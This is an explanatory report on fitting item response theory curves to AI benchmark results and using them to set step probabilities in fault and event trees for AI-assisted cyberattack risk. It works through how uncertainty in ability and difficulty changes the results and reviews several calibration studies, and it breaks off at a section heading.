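# Item response theory and the probability that an AI model completes a step in a harmful task

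## What item response theory measures and what a risk tree needs

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models from educational testing. It gives each test-taker a number for ability and each question a number for difficulty, and uses the two to calculate the probability that the test-taker answers the question correctly. The organisers of PISA and TIMSS, the large international comparisons of school systems, use IRT to report their results, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) note in their review *Item Response Theory*. Over the past decade, researchers have also fitted IRT to the results of AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks.

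To estimate how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack is to succeed, risk analysts break the attack into steps, arrange the steps in a tree and assign each one a probability. The AI model's capability affects these probabilities, so the tree needs a conditional probability, P(step succeeds | capability). An IRT curve has this form, since it plots the probability of success against ability. At present, the probabilities in the tree come mostly from expert judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) describes asking specialists how likely a step is to succeed, given a particular tested capability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) does this for nine kinds of cyberattack, using human and simulated experts and measuring capability by scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks.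 A fitted curve could replace part of that judgement with data, provided that the step behaves like a test question and the curve's probabilities are accurate, not just correctly ranked.

### From a table of results to a curve

IRT starts from a response matrix. Each row is a test-taker, each column is an item (one question or task), and each cell holds 1 for success or 0 for failure. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, the rows for question-answering benchmarks are AI models. The rows for long practical tasks are combinations of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and a way to act over many steps, so the ability IRT estimates is partly due to the scaffold. Some cells may be empty. LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming problems, has 72 AI models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells hold a result because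 the older AI models were tested only on the earlier problems. Newer AI models tend to be more able, so the gaps are not random.

The simplest formula, the one-parameter or Rasch formula, uses only the gap between ability θ and difficulty b:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination a for each item, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

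P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The three-parameter formula adds a floor c, for items that a test-taker can get right by guessing:

P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Plotting any of these for one item across all abilities gives an item characteristic curve. For example, a hacking task might have b = 1, a = 1.5 and no guessing. For an AI model at ability 0, a(θ − b) is −1.5 and the probability of success is 18%. The probability rises to 50% at ability 1 and 82% at ability 2. Here a(θ − b) is the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). A guessing floor of 0.25 raises the three probabilities to 39%, 62.5% and 86%, so b marks the ability at which the probability is halfway between the floor and 100%, instead of 50%.

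Guessing matters for multiple-choice questions and much less for attacks. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, left out the guessing floor when they analysed video games, because a random player scores poorly. The same reasoning applies to a task whose solution is a secret string on a locked server. The lack of a ceiling is a bigger problem for risk work. All three formulas approach 100% as ability rises, but a real target may be offline or already repaired, and then no amount of ability helps. A four-parameter version adds a ceiling, but few people use it.

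### Estimating ability and difficulty together

We can't observe θ or b directly, so we have to estimate both from the same table of ones and zeros. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe the classic procedure, which goes back to Birnbaum. It starts with a rough ability for every test-taker, such as its number of correct answers. With those abilities fixed, it finds the a and b for each item that make the results in that item's column most probable. Then, with the item values fixed, it finds the θ for each test-taker that makes the results in that test-taker's row most probable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

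The model can be fitted by maximising either a joint or a marginal likelihood. The joint likelihood treats every θ as an unknown constant. The marginal likelihood treats the θs as draws from a population, often a normal one, and averages over that population when estimating the item parameters. Chen and colleagues consider the marginal likelihood a more solid basis for inference, and show that the two approaches converge when there are many test-takers and many items.

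Item difficulties often have to be estimated from only a few AI models. The Stanford collection holds results for 134 combinations of AI model and scaffold on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, but for only 8 AI models on the 40 tasks of Cybench, a widely used cybersecurity benchmark. Under the one-parameter formula, each result adds at most 0.25 units of statistical information about an item's difficulty. Eight results leave a standard error of at least 0.71 on that difficulty, even if every model's ability is known exactly. A prediction of 50% then has a 95% range from about 20% to 80%. With 134 results, the range narrows to about 42% to 58%.

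The information in a single result is a²P(1 − P), which peaks at P = 50%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses this quantity to choose the most useful next question for each AI model. An item that an AI model solves 2% of the time yields about a thirteenth of the information of one that it solves half the time. This is a problem for risk trees, because the analyst often most wants to know about rare successes, and results on those items give the fit the least information.

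Once the analyst has estimated a and b for each item, placing a new AI model on the scale requires only that model's row of results. The analyst holds a and b fixed and finds the θ that makes the row most probable. Hofmann and colleagues fitted their curves to 102 language models and placed others on the scale this way. The method gives no finite estimate for an AI model that solves every item, because a higher θ always makes an all-correct row more probable. A prior over plausible abilities keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends a good deal on the prior.

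### A scale with no natural zero

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability, because the formula depends only on the difference θ − b. Stretching the scale has no effect either, as long as a shrinks to match. The hacking task above, with a = 1.5 and b = 1, has an 82% probability of success at θ = 2. On a scale where these numbers become a = 0.015, b = 600 and θ = 700, the probability is still 82%. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which applies a related method to AI, notes that the choice of scale for this sort of hidden quantity is arbitrary. The usual convention sets the mean ability to 0 and its variance to 1.

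An ability (θ) of 2 is not twice an ability of 1, and θ alone does not determine the probability that an AI model completes a step. If a new AI model has an ability of 1.8, an analyst cannot calculate its probability of completing a phishing step until someone has estimated that step's difficulty and discrimination on the same scale. Separate fits also produce separate scales, which can be compared only if the fits share items or AI models.

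Differences in ability are meaningful, though how much depends on the formula. Under the one-parameter (Rasch) formula, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every item. Under the two-parameter formula, the multiplier is e^a, which varies by item and is about 4.5 for the hacking task above. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, concludes that the data establish a common unit only under the Rasch formula, while the two-parameter formula's unit is set by convention. This matters little for filling in a risk tree, which uses only the probability.

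### What the formulas assume

Local independence is the assumption that, once ability is fixed, success on one item does not change the probability of success on another. The probability of a whole row of results is then the product of the probabilities of its cells, and the fitting procedure relies on this. The assumption fails when items share something that θ does not capture. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the examples of questions about the same reading passage and items with a common prompt template. Analysts can look for such failures by checking whether the errors on pairs of items are correlated. The steps of a single attack share far more than a prompt template, so combining several steps is a separate problem.

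Most applications also assume a single ability dimension. A single θ cannot show that one AI model is better than another at mathematics but worse at coding. Hofmann and colleagues got better results from a separate one-dimensional fit for each of their six benchmarks than from one fit across all six or from fits with several dimensions. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that versions with more than one dimension replace the curve with a surface.

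Another, less discussed assumption is that the test-takers are independent of one another. This is roughly true of schoolchildren in different towns but not of AI models that share a base version or training data, so results from a hundred models may contain far fewer than a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

Success probabilities are easier to estimate for AI models than for people. A person remembers a question, so an examiner sees only one answer and has to infer the probability behind it. An AI model that starts afresh each time can attempt the same item a hundred times, and the share of successes estimates the probability directly. The analyst can then compare the curve with the observed frequency for each model and item. Close agreement would still not establish what θ measures. If the answers to a coding benchmark were in the training data, the curves may fit well but describe memorisation.

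### From examinations to AI models

Psychologists worked on ideas related to item response theory from the 1930s, but Chen and colleagues credit two works of the 1960s with laying its foundation. Rasch published the one-parameter formula in 1960. In 1968, Lord and Novick set out a general framework, and Birnbaum introduced the two- and three-parameter logistic formulas, which testing bodies still use.

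The survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) already contained an item response curve. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, were by their own account the first to use the method in language processing. They took 180 pairs of sentences, for which the task is to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They collected about a thousand human answers to each pair and fitted the curves to those answers rather than to answers from AI systems. An ability score of 1.2 therefore meant that an AI system was 1.2 standard deviations above the average person in the sample. They also found that systems with high accuracy did not always have high ability scores, since the ability estimate depends on which items a system gets right.

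In *Evaluation in artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2017) argued more broadly for measuring abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. A year later, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo fitted two-parameter curves to the results of AI systems playing Atari and other video games. They used the AI systems as the population and warned that every estimate depends on which systems and problems are included. Most later work has also used AI systems as the population, unlike Lalor and colleagues, so an "average" ability now usually means the average of whatever AI models someone happened to test.

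### Fault trees, event trees and two kinds of basic event

A fault tree starts from the top event, which the analyst wants to prevent, and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect events to their causes. An AND gate requires all the causes to occur, and an OR gate requires at least one. The analyst assigns probabilities directly to the basic events, where the branches end. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event through a series of yes-or-no branches, each of which also needs a probability. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) describe both in NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, and Touzet and colleagues adapt them to AI.

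Suppose a criminal gang tries to encrypt a small firm's files for ransom. An event tree for the attack could have three branches: whether the gang gets into the network, whether it then gains administrator rights, and whether it encrypts the files before anyone notices. A fault tree can sit under the first branch, with an OR gate above two basic events: an employee types a password into a fake login page, or the gang breaks in through an unpatched server. These basic events are mostly the attacker's successes, rather than the breakdowns that are typical of an engineer's tree, so an analyst doesn't need to convert a probability of success on a test item into a probability of failure.

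The original *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981) by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues advises analysts who want a probability to break the tree down only to the level where they can obtain failure data. For an AI model, that means stopping at steps that resemble benchmark tasks. The task and the step must also have similar starting conditions, because each probability in an event tree is conditional on the events before it. For example, a benchmark task that begins with a foothold inside the network can help estimate the probability that the model gains administrator rights from there. If the task begins outside the network, the model must also get in, so its success rate combines two branches.

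A tree also contains only the routes that its author thought realistic. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, regard this as a particular weakness with AI systems, which can find routes to failure that are missing from the tree. More accurate probabilities for the existing branches don't account for these missing routes.

The basic events that depend on AI come in two kinds. In the first, the AI model completes a task alone, such as finding and exploiting the unpatched server. The actor is then the same in the tree and the response matrix, an AI model with its scaffold, so an IRT curve is at least a candidate for the event's probability.

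In the second kind, a human completes the task with the AI model's help, such as a novice who uses a chatbot to build the fake login page. An ordinary response matrix has no row for that pair. If the novice would succeed 5% of the time unaided and 15% of the time with help, the uplift is 10 percentage points, and neither success rate lies on the AI model's own curve. A more able AI model does not necessarily provide more uplift. An AI model that fails the whole task alone may still help an expert past a single obstacle, while a much stronger one may add little for a novice who cannot follow its instructions. Murray and colleagues call the gain in an attack's probability of success "efficacy uplift" and measure it against a baseline with little or no use of AI. For a related reason, Touzet and colleagues insist that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and not its output.

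### Good ranking and good probabilities

Predictions are calibrated when predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predictions are from calibration. The analyst sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the mean prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, weighting each bin by its size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, and lower is better. AUC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, and a value of 0.5 is no better than random ranking.

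These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose an AI model's true chance of success is 50% on half of a large set of tasks and 10% on the other half, so it succeeds on 30% overall. The table compares three ways of predicting its results.

| Predictions | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values, 50% and 10% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| The average, 30%, for every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
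| The true values with 2 subtracted from the log-odds, 12% and 1.5% | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

Predicting the average success rate for every task gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero if the observed rate matches that average. On real data the two would differ slightly, so the ECE would be near zero. But this method makes the same prediction for easy and hard tasks, so a low ECE means little without evidence that the predictions also separate the tasks.

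Subtracting 2 from every log-odds does the opposite. It turns 50% into 12% but leaves the order of the tasks, and hence the AUC, unchanged. On a one-parameter IRT scale, an analyst would make this kind of error by setting every difficulty 2 units too low or too high. This could easily happen when laboratory tasks stand in for attacks on defended targets, and readers would not be able to detect it from a study that reports only AUC.

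How much error is acceptable also depends on the true probability of the step. If the true probability is 50% and the prediction is 55%, any estimate of harm proportional to that probability will be 10% too high. If the true probability is 2% and the prediction is 7%, the estimate will be 3.5 times what it should be. ECE weights the two errors equally, at 0.05 each, and the Brier score rises by 0.0025 in both cases. It is also hard to tell 2% from 7% by experiment. An AI model with a true success rate of 7% on a task will succeed at most once in 50 attempts about 13% of the time. Many steps in a serious attack probably lie in this low range for all but the strongest AI models, so the average error over a whole benchmark is a weak guide to the error on those steps.

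### A ladder of tests

Every measure above depends on which results the analyst kept out of the fit. In the easiest test, the analyst hides random cells of the response matrix, fits the curves to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. The AI model's other results already give an estimate of θ, and the item's other results give an estimate of b. Closely related AI models make the test even easier, since a hidden answer may be nearly the same as a related model's visible one. Hiding all the results of the newest AI models is stricter and closer to what a risk analyst faces before a release.

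Results on held-out items are harder to predict because no AI model's result on them enters the fit. Their difficulty has to be estimated from other information, perhaps the time a human expert needs or a rating of the skills involved. The same is true of a new attack step until someone builds a test of it.

When a whole benchmark is held out of the fit, its format, scaffold and scoring rules may all differ from those of the benchmarks used in the fit. The difficulties of its tasks are unknown, and it may measure a different ability. Some tests on held-out benchmarks check less than they appear to. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, judge their ability estimates by how well they predict an AI model's rank on a second benchmark aimed at the same capability, which checks the order of the models but not their probabilities of success.

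Real-world steps also differ from benchmark tasks. A company's network has no answer key, its defenders react, and one clumsy attempt may end the attack, whereas a benchmark usually allows another run. Records of how often attackers fail are scarce. If the basic event involves a human, its probability also depends on that person's skill and persistence. Touzet and colleagues write that historical data are lacking and that test environments close to the real world are intractable. They list validated mappings from laboratory results to real-world risk as future work.

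## A worked attack tree: from fitted curve to event probability

Even with an accurate item characteristic curve for every step of an attack, an analyst can get the wrong probability for the whole attack by multiplying the step probabilities. This example uses an abstract attack and illustrative numbers. An AI model works alone through three steps, all of which must succeed. Each step follows a two-parameter curve with discrimination a = 1.5, and the difficulties are b = −1, 0 and 1.

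### When the ability is known

If θ = 0.5, the log-odds of success on the three steps are 2.25, 0.75 and −0.75. The probabilities are 0.90, 0.68 and 0.32, and their product, 0.20, is the probability that the AI model completes the attack.

The step probabilities can be multiplied here because of local independence, which means that once θ is fixed, success on step 1 does not change the probability of success on step 2. Fault trees rest on a very similar assumption. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines the probability of the top event assuming that all basic events are independent, and calls this standard because the gates are supposed to capture every dependency. But no gate in the attack tree represents the AI model's ability, so the two assumptions agree only while θ is a single known number.

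### When the ability is uncertain

In practice θ is an estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks it is either −0.5 or 1.5, with equal chance. The mean is still 0.5.

| | θ = −0.5 | θ = 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (b = −1) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Step 2 (b = 0) | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Step 3 (b = 1) | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| All three steps | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

The attack succeeds with probability 0.31. The same AI model attempts all three steps, so they tend to succeed together or fail together. Multiplying the three averaged step probabilities ignores this and gives 0.20, which is too low by more than a third. That calculation would be correct if someone tossed a coin before each step to decide whether a weak or a strong AI model would attempt it.

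Working through the attack in order gives the same result. Before it starts, the chance that θ is 1.5 is 0.50. If step 1 succeeds, that chance rises to 0.59, because a strong AI model was more likely to succeed. If step 2 also succeeds, it rises to 0.80. The probability of success on step 3 is then 0.56, compared with 0.39 in the table. The success probabilities for the three steps are therefore 0.83, 0.67 and 0.56, which multiply to 0.31. An event tree is correct if its branches use these conditional probabilities. Putting 0.39 on the third branch is a mistake because it ignores the evidence that the first two successes provide about the AI model's ability.

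The size of the error depends on how uncertain θ is. If the two possible abilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the attack succeeds with probability 0.21 and multiplying the averages gives 0.20, a difference that hardly matters. An analyst can estimate θ with a standard error of 0.3 using about 20 test tasks, if their difficulty is close to the AI model's ability and their discrimination is 1.5. Thorough testing therefore removes most of the error for one AI model with one scaffold. But the analyst may not know which AI model an attacker will use or how good the attacker's scaffold will be, and more testing of one combination won't remove that uncertainty.

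### Evaluate the tree first, then average

The general recipe is to choose a value of θ, read every step's probability off its curve at that value, and work through the gates to get the probability of the top event. The analyst repeats this for other values of θ and averages the results, weighting each value by how plausible it is:

P(attack succeeds) = sum over θ of [weight of θ × P(attack succeeds | θ)]

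For a continuous range of abilities, the sum becomes an integral, which most analysts would estimate by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of several thousand rounds, the program draws one θ, uses it for every step and evaluates the tree. The average over all rounds estimates the integral. If the program instead draws a new θ for each step, it will return 0.20 for the example above, however many rounds it runs.

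Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe a graphical equivalent in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They build their trees inside a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events influence which others. When several steps share a cause, such as the attacker's skill, the analyst can add that cause as a parent of each step. The AI model's ability could be such a parent.

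Reliability engineers have long known that the order of the two operations matters. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, warn that combining the average probabilities of basic events does not give the average probability of the top event. Their averages are over time rather than ability. Suppose a safety system has two identical channels, and the probability that a channel has failed rises steadily from zero just after an inspection to q just before the next one. Each channel's average is q/2, so multiplying the averages gives q²/4 for a double failure. The correct average is q²/3, a third higher, because both channels are least reliable at the same time.

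Nuclear risk analysis offers a closer precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "state-of-knowledge correlation" for the correlation that arises when analysts estimate the probabilities of two or more basic events from the same data. If a plant has two pumps of the same type, the analyst estimates one failure rate and uses it for both, so an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for the other. In its guidance on uncertainty in reactor risk assessments, the NRC warns that ignoring this correlation leads analysts to underestimate both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it.

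In reactors, the effect on the total is often small. Choi (2017), in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*, gives two reasons: many different kinds of failure contribute to the risk of core damage, and plant-specific data reduce the number of inputs that depend on a common pool. Neither reason applies well to the attack tree, because the same θ enters every step.

Averaging also hides information. In the example, 0.31 is the correct probability for a single attack, but the analyst believes that the AI model succeeds either 2% or 60% of the time. The NRC guidance generally recommends calculating a distribution as well as a mean, and the same simulation produces both. From the distribution, a decision-maker could see that a few more tests, enough to separate the two abilities, could move the estimate down to about 0.02 or up to about 0.60.

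### When a step's difficulty is uncertain

So far we have treated the difficulties as known exactly, but the estimate of b may be far off for a step that no AI model has attempted. Suppose nobody has tested a model on step 3, and the analyst's uncertainty about its difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With θ fixed at 0.5, averaging over the possible difficulties raises the probability of success from 0.32 to about 0.37.

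The proportional change is much larger for a harder step. A step with b = 3 has a probability of 0.023 at the best guess, but with the same uncertainty about b, the average is about 0.054, more than twice as high. The average is higher because of the curve's shape. If the true difficulty is 2 instead of 3, the probability rises by 0.072, to 0.095, but if it is 4, the probability falls by only 0.018, to 0.005. About 60% of the average comes from the one-in-six chance that b is below 2. For a rare event, uncertainty about the difficulty can therefore matter as much as the best guess.

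For an easy step, the same uncertainty lowers the probability instead, from 0.90 to 0.84 for step 1. In general, uncertainty about difficulty moves a step's probability towards one half, which changes the probability of a likely step modestly but multiplies that of a very unlikely step by a large factor.

The next table applies both kinds of uncertainty to the whole attack. The middle column is for the original attack, and the right-hand column is for a version whose third step has difficulty 3. Uncertain ability means that ability takes one of the two equally likely values used above. Uncertain difficulty means that only the third step's difficulty varies, with a standard deviation of 1.

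| | Third step has b = 1 | Third step has b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and difficulty known | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| Difficulty uncertain | 0.23 | 0.033 |
| Ability uncertain | 0.31 | 0.043 |
| Both uncertain | 0.30 | 0.073 |

Within each column, every row uses the same best guesses. The answer in the right-hand column still varies fivefold, so an analyst who used only the best guesses would badly understate the risk of the harder attack. The middle column varies less. Once ability is uncertain, adding uncertainty about difficulty lowers the probability from 0.31 to 0.30, because nearly all the successes come from the case where θ = 1.5. In that case step 3 has a probability of 0.68, and uncertainty about difficulty pulls it towards one half.

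Errors in difficulty estimates can also be shared between steps. Suppose an attack consists of two untested steps, both with an estimated b = 3, and θ is known to be 0.5. If both estimates are exactly right, the attack has a success probability of about 0.0005. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, each step's success probability averages 0.054, and the attack's is about 0.003. But both estimates may come from the same expert or formula. If the error is identical for both steps, the attack's probability is about 0.010, roughly twenty times the first figure. When steps share an error, the simulation should draw it once per round, as it does with θ.

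Large trees make this worse. To save computing time, analysts often discard combinations of events whose calculated probability falls below a cut-off. The NRC guidance notes that ignoring the correlation can lead them to discard combinations they should have kept. In the example, a cut-off of 0.001 would remove an attack whose actual probability is 0.010.

### OR gates

The gates so far have all been AND gates. With an OR gate, the error from multiplying averages changes direction. Suppose an attacker can get past an obstacle by either of two routes, with difficulties 0 and 1 and a = 1.5 as before, and the AI model tries both. At θ = 0.5, the routes succeed with probabilities 0.68 and 0.32. Both fail with probability 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.22, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.78.

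Now let θ be −0.5 or 1.5 again. The probability that at least one route works is 0.39 for the weaker AI model and 0.97 for the stronger one, an average of 0.68. Combining the averaged route probabilities, 0.61 and 0.39, gives 0.76, which is too high. A second route is most useful when the first has failed, but that failure is also evidence that the AI model is weak and will fail on the second.

Most trees contain both kinds of gate, and the two errors partly cancel. If the attacker needs one of these two routes and then a further step with b = 1, the correct probability is 0.35, while combining the average probabilities gives 0.30. In a larger tree it is hard to tell in advance which error will be larger, so it is safer to evaluate the whole tree at each θ.

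Two further mistakes are possible even when θ is known. One is to combine complete paths that share a step. At θ = 0.5, the tree just described has a probability of 0.78 × 0.32 = 0.25. If the analyst instead calculates the probability of each complete path, 0.22 and 0.10, and joins them with an OR gate, the result is 0.30, because this gives the attacker two independent tries at a final step that the tree contains only once. Murray and colleagues' methodology paper recommends calculating shared steps directly for this reason.

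The other mistake is to use an OR gate where the attacker can take only one route. The same paper has a "CHOICE" gate for cases where choosing one option rules out the others, perhaps because a second attempt would expose the attacker. With this gate, an attacker who picks the easier route succeeds with probability 0.68 instead of 0.78.

An OR gate can also combine whole attacks. Suppose an attacker uses the same AI model for the original three-step attack on ten unconnected firms. Each attack has a 0.31 probability of success, so if the attacks were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 0.98. But the ten attacks share the same θ. If θ is −0.5, the probability of at least one success is only 0.19, and if θ is 1.5, it is almost 1. The average is 0.59. The expected number of successes is 3.1 in both calculations, so an analyst who needs only the expected number of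 victims can ignore this dependence. Repeated attempts at a single step also form an OR gate, but they may share even more than θ, since the same obstacle can block every attempt.

### What the recipe needs

The calculation itself is easy. The inputs are harder to get, and the recipe needs four of them.

The calculation needs a posterior for ability, meaning a probability distribution over θ that takes the test results into account. A single estimate leaves nothing to average over, and a conventional confidence interval is not a probability distribution. An earlier edition of the NRC guidance says that analysts of reactor data can carry Bayesian distributions through fault trees and event trees, but that doing the same with confidence intervals is difficult or impossible. The posterior should also describe the system that the attacker would use. If the test used a basic scaffold and attackers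 are likely to build a better one, the distribution has to be wider, and probably centered higher, than the test results alone suggest.

Every real step also needs a difficulty estimate, with a standard deviation that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. For a step that closely matches a tested item, the fit provides both. For other steps, the difficulty must come from task features or expert ratings, and the table above shows how much the standard deviation matters when the step is hard.

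The slope, a, matters a great deal for hard steps. At θ = 0.5, a step with b = 3 has a probability of 0.076 if a = 1, 0.023 if a = 1.5 and 0.007 if a = 2. For a step with b = 1, the same slopes give 0.38, 0.32 and 0.27. An untested step has no data from which to estimate a slope, so the analyst has to borrow one from similar items or use a one-parameter fit, which gives every item the same slope. Either way, the simulation should vary the slope from round to round, as it does ability and difficulty.

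Finally, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the test items and the real steps lie on one scale. Suppose working defences make every real step one unit harder than the test item that represents it. With θ = 0.5, the probability of completing the original three-step attack then falls from 0.20 to 0.02. A shift in the opposite direction would raise it to 0.60. These changes are larger than most of the effects described above, and more testing on the same items would not reveal them, because the shift is a difference between the items and the real steps. The best evidence would be results from several AI models on both the test items and realistic versions of the steps. If a single ability value for each model predicted both sets of results, the common scale would be plausible. Without such evidence, the analyst can only guess the size of the shift and include that guess in the simulation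 as another error shared by all the steps.

### When steps share more than an AI model

Even with all four inputs, the recipe can give the wrong probability. It assumes that the outcomes of the steps are related only through θ, but the steps often take place on the same network, against the same defenders.

Suppose the AI model's ability is exactly 0.5, but firms differ. Weak security makes every step one unit easier at half of them, and strong security makes every step one unit harder at the rest. Across all firms, the three steps succeed 83%, 61% and 39% of the time, and well-fitted curves would give those probabilities correctly. Multiplying them gives 20%, but the AI model completes the whole attack at 31% of firms. These numbers match the example with uncertain ability because making every step one unit easier has the same effect as making the AI model one unit more able.

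The analyst can handle this in a similar way, by adding a variable for the target's security, evaluating the tree for each combination of ability and security, and averaging over both. Touzet and colleagues give a related example, a Bayesian network in which the risk of an AI-enabled attack depends jointly on the AI model's capability, the attacker's resources and the target's vulnerability. They also observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

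Data for such a variable are scarce. Most benchmark tasks run in separate environments, so their results can't show whether success on one part of a network predicts success on another. Measuring this requires tests of whole attacks against a range of targets. Earthquake analysts have a comparable problem with nuclear reactors, whose components can fail together. An NRC report recommends separating the variability that components share from the variability that is independent for each one, and calculating the probability of joint failure from both.

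Defenders can also make the steps less likely to succeed together. Suppose the curves are accurate when defenders suspect nothing, but a successful step 1 sets off an alarm half the time, which makes each later step one unit harder. At θ = 0.5, the probability of the full attack falls from 0.20 to 0.11. Multiplying the original step probabilities would now overstate the risk, although it understated the risk when firms were unequal.

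The steps can also be linked through the AI model's own work, because in a long attack the model relies on notes and partial results from earlier stages. If it misreads the network layout in step 1 but still completes that step, the same mistake may cause it to fail in step 3. A benchmark that starts every task from a clean, correct state would not record this kind of failure.

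## General benchmarks: predicted success on held-out answers and tasks

The attack-tree method needs fitted curves that give accurate probabilities. Their accuracy is easiest to check on general benchmarks of coding, mathematics and knowledge, because these offer thousands of items with clear answers, and many AI models have attempted the same items. If the predictions are inaccurate on these benchmarks, they are unlikely to be accurate for the steps of an attack.

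### Held-out answers

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 AI models, from GPT-4.1 mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on coding, mathematics and expert knowledge. Each area had 200 or 300 items marked right or wrong, and each model attempted every item once. The researchers fitted a two-parameter curve to every item. They also used open-ended questions, scored by an AI model trained to predict human preferences, so this is not a plain two-parameter fit.

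The predictions were tested on a random 20% of the pairs of AI model and item, which were left out when the curves were fitted. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the area, so predicted probabilities and observed frequencies differed by 4 to 7 percentage points on average. For a step with a probability near 50%, that would be good enough for most risk estimates.

But this is interpolation, because for each hidden coding result, the fit used about 14 other AI models' results on the same item and the same AI model's results on about 240 other items. A risk analyst often lacks one of these sets of results, because nobody has yet tested the AI model or built a test of the attack step.

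ECE can also be low when predictions for single pairs are far off. If the prediction is 30% for every pair in a group, but the true probability is 10% for half of them and 50% for the other half, the errors cancel out and the group adds nothing to ECE. One attempt per pair is not enough to detect these errors.

### Forty attempts at every item

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) ran each of nine open-weight AI models (4 to 72 billion parameters) 40 times on every item, which gives each model-item pair an observed pass rate. The items mostly measure behavior: whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless requests that look dangerous, follows instructions with several constraints, and sticks to a correct fact when a user disputes it.

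The researchers hid 10% of the pairs at random and predicted their pass rates with a one-parameter fit. The root-mean-square error was 22 to 26 percentage points across the four kinds of item. Chance explains little of this error, since a pass rate from 40 attempts has a standard error of at most 8 points.

Squaring these errors gives Brier scores of 0.05 to 0.07 as Wang and colleagues define them, with the pass rate in place of a single outcome. An ordinary Brier score would be higher, because a prediction of 50% scores 0.25 on single attempts even when it is correct. These figures are therefore not comparable with Brier scores from studies that use one attempt per pair.

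These items were also harder to predict than most, because Wang and colleagues kept an item only if at least one AI model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. This excludes items that every AI model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A low ECE can't rule out errors of the same size in Li and colleagues' predictions, though Wang and colleagues' results don't show that those predictions have such errors.

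Calibrated probabilities can still be useful when single predictions are wrong. If an attack step were drawn at random from all the pairs with a prediction of 30%, 30% would be the right number to put in the tree. But analysts choose the steps an attacker must complete to cause serious harm, and in the example above, those could come mostly from the half with a true probability of 10%.

### Held-out tasks

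In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) made a harder kind of prediction with a much larger dataset, WILD. It holds the results of 65 AI models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. A "task" here is a set of questions on one subject or of one type, such as college biology. For each of 20 random splits, the researchers fitted curves to the results of 55 models and treated the other 10 as new.

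Each new AI model answered a few items from 16 of the tasks. After every answer, the procedure updated its estimate of the AI model's abilities and picked the most informative item next. The researchers then predicted the AI model's average score on 112 other tasks. The mean absolute error was below 7 percentage points after 16 items and below 6 after 128. Part of this error is unavoidable because each score comes from 128 questions, and chance alone moves such a score by about 3.5 points on average when the true rate is near 50%.

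The fit was multidimensional, with one general ability and a few narrower ones. The extra dimensions made little difference after 16 items, but after 128 they gave a lower error than a one-dimensional fit on every task.

The 112 tasks were new only to the 10 test AI models. The other 55 models had answered every item in them, so the fit already included estimates of the items' difficulty. The result is therefore encouraging for an analyst assessing a newly released AI model on a step that many others have attempted, since a short, well-chosen test may be enough to place the new model on the scale. It does not help with predictions for a step that no AI model has tried.

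The splits were also random, so the test models were not generally stronger than those used for fitting. But an analyst assessing the next frontier model has to predict beyond the range of the data. The main results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, although a small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear loss of accuracy. Krumdick and colleagues warn that most of their items are short, and that long tasks with many steps may require other abilities.

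### Why an accurate average is not enough

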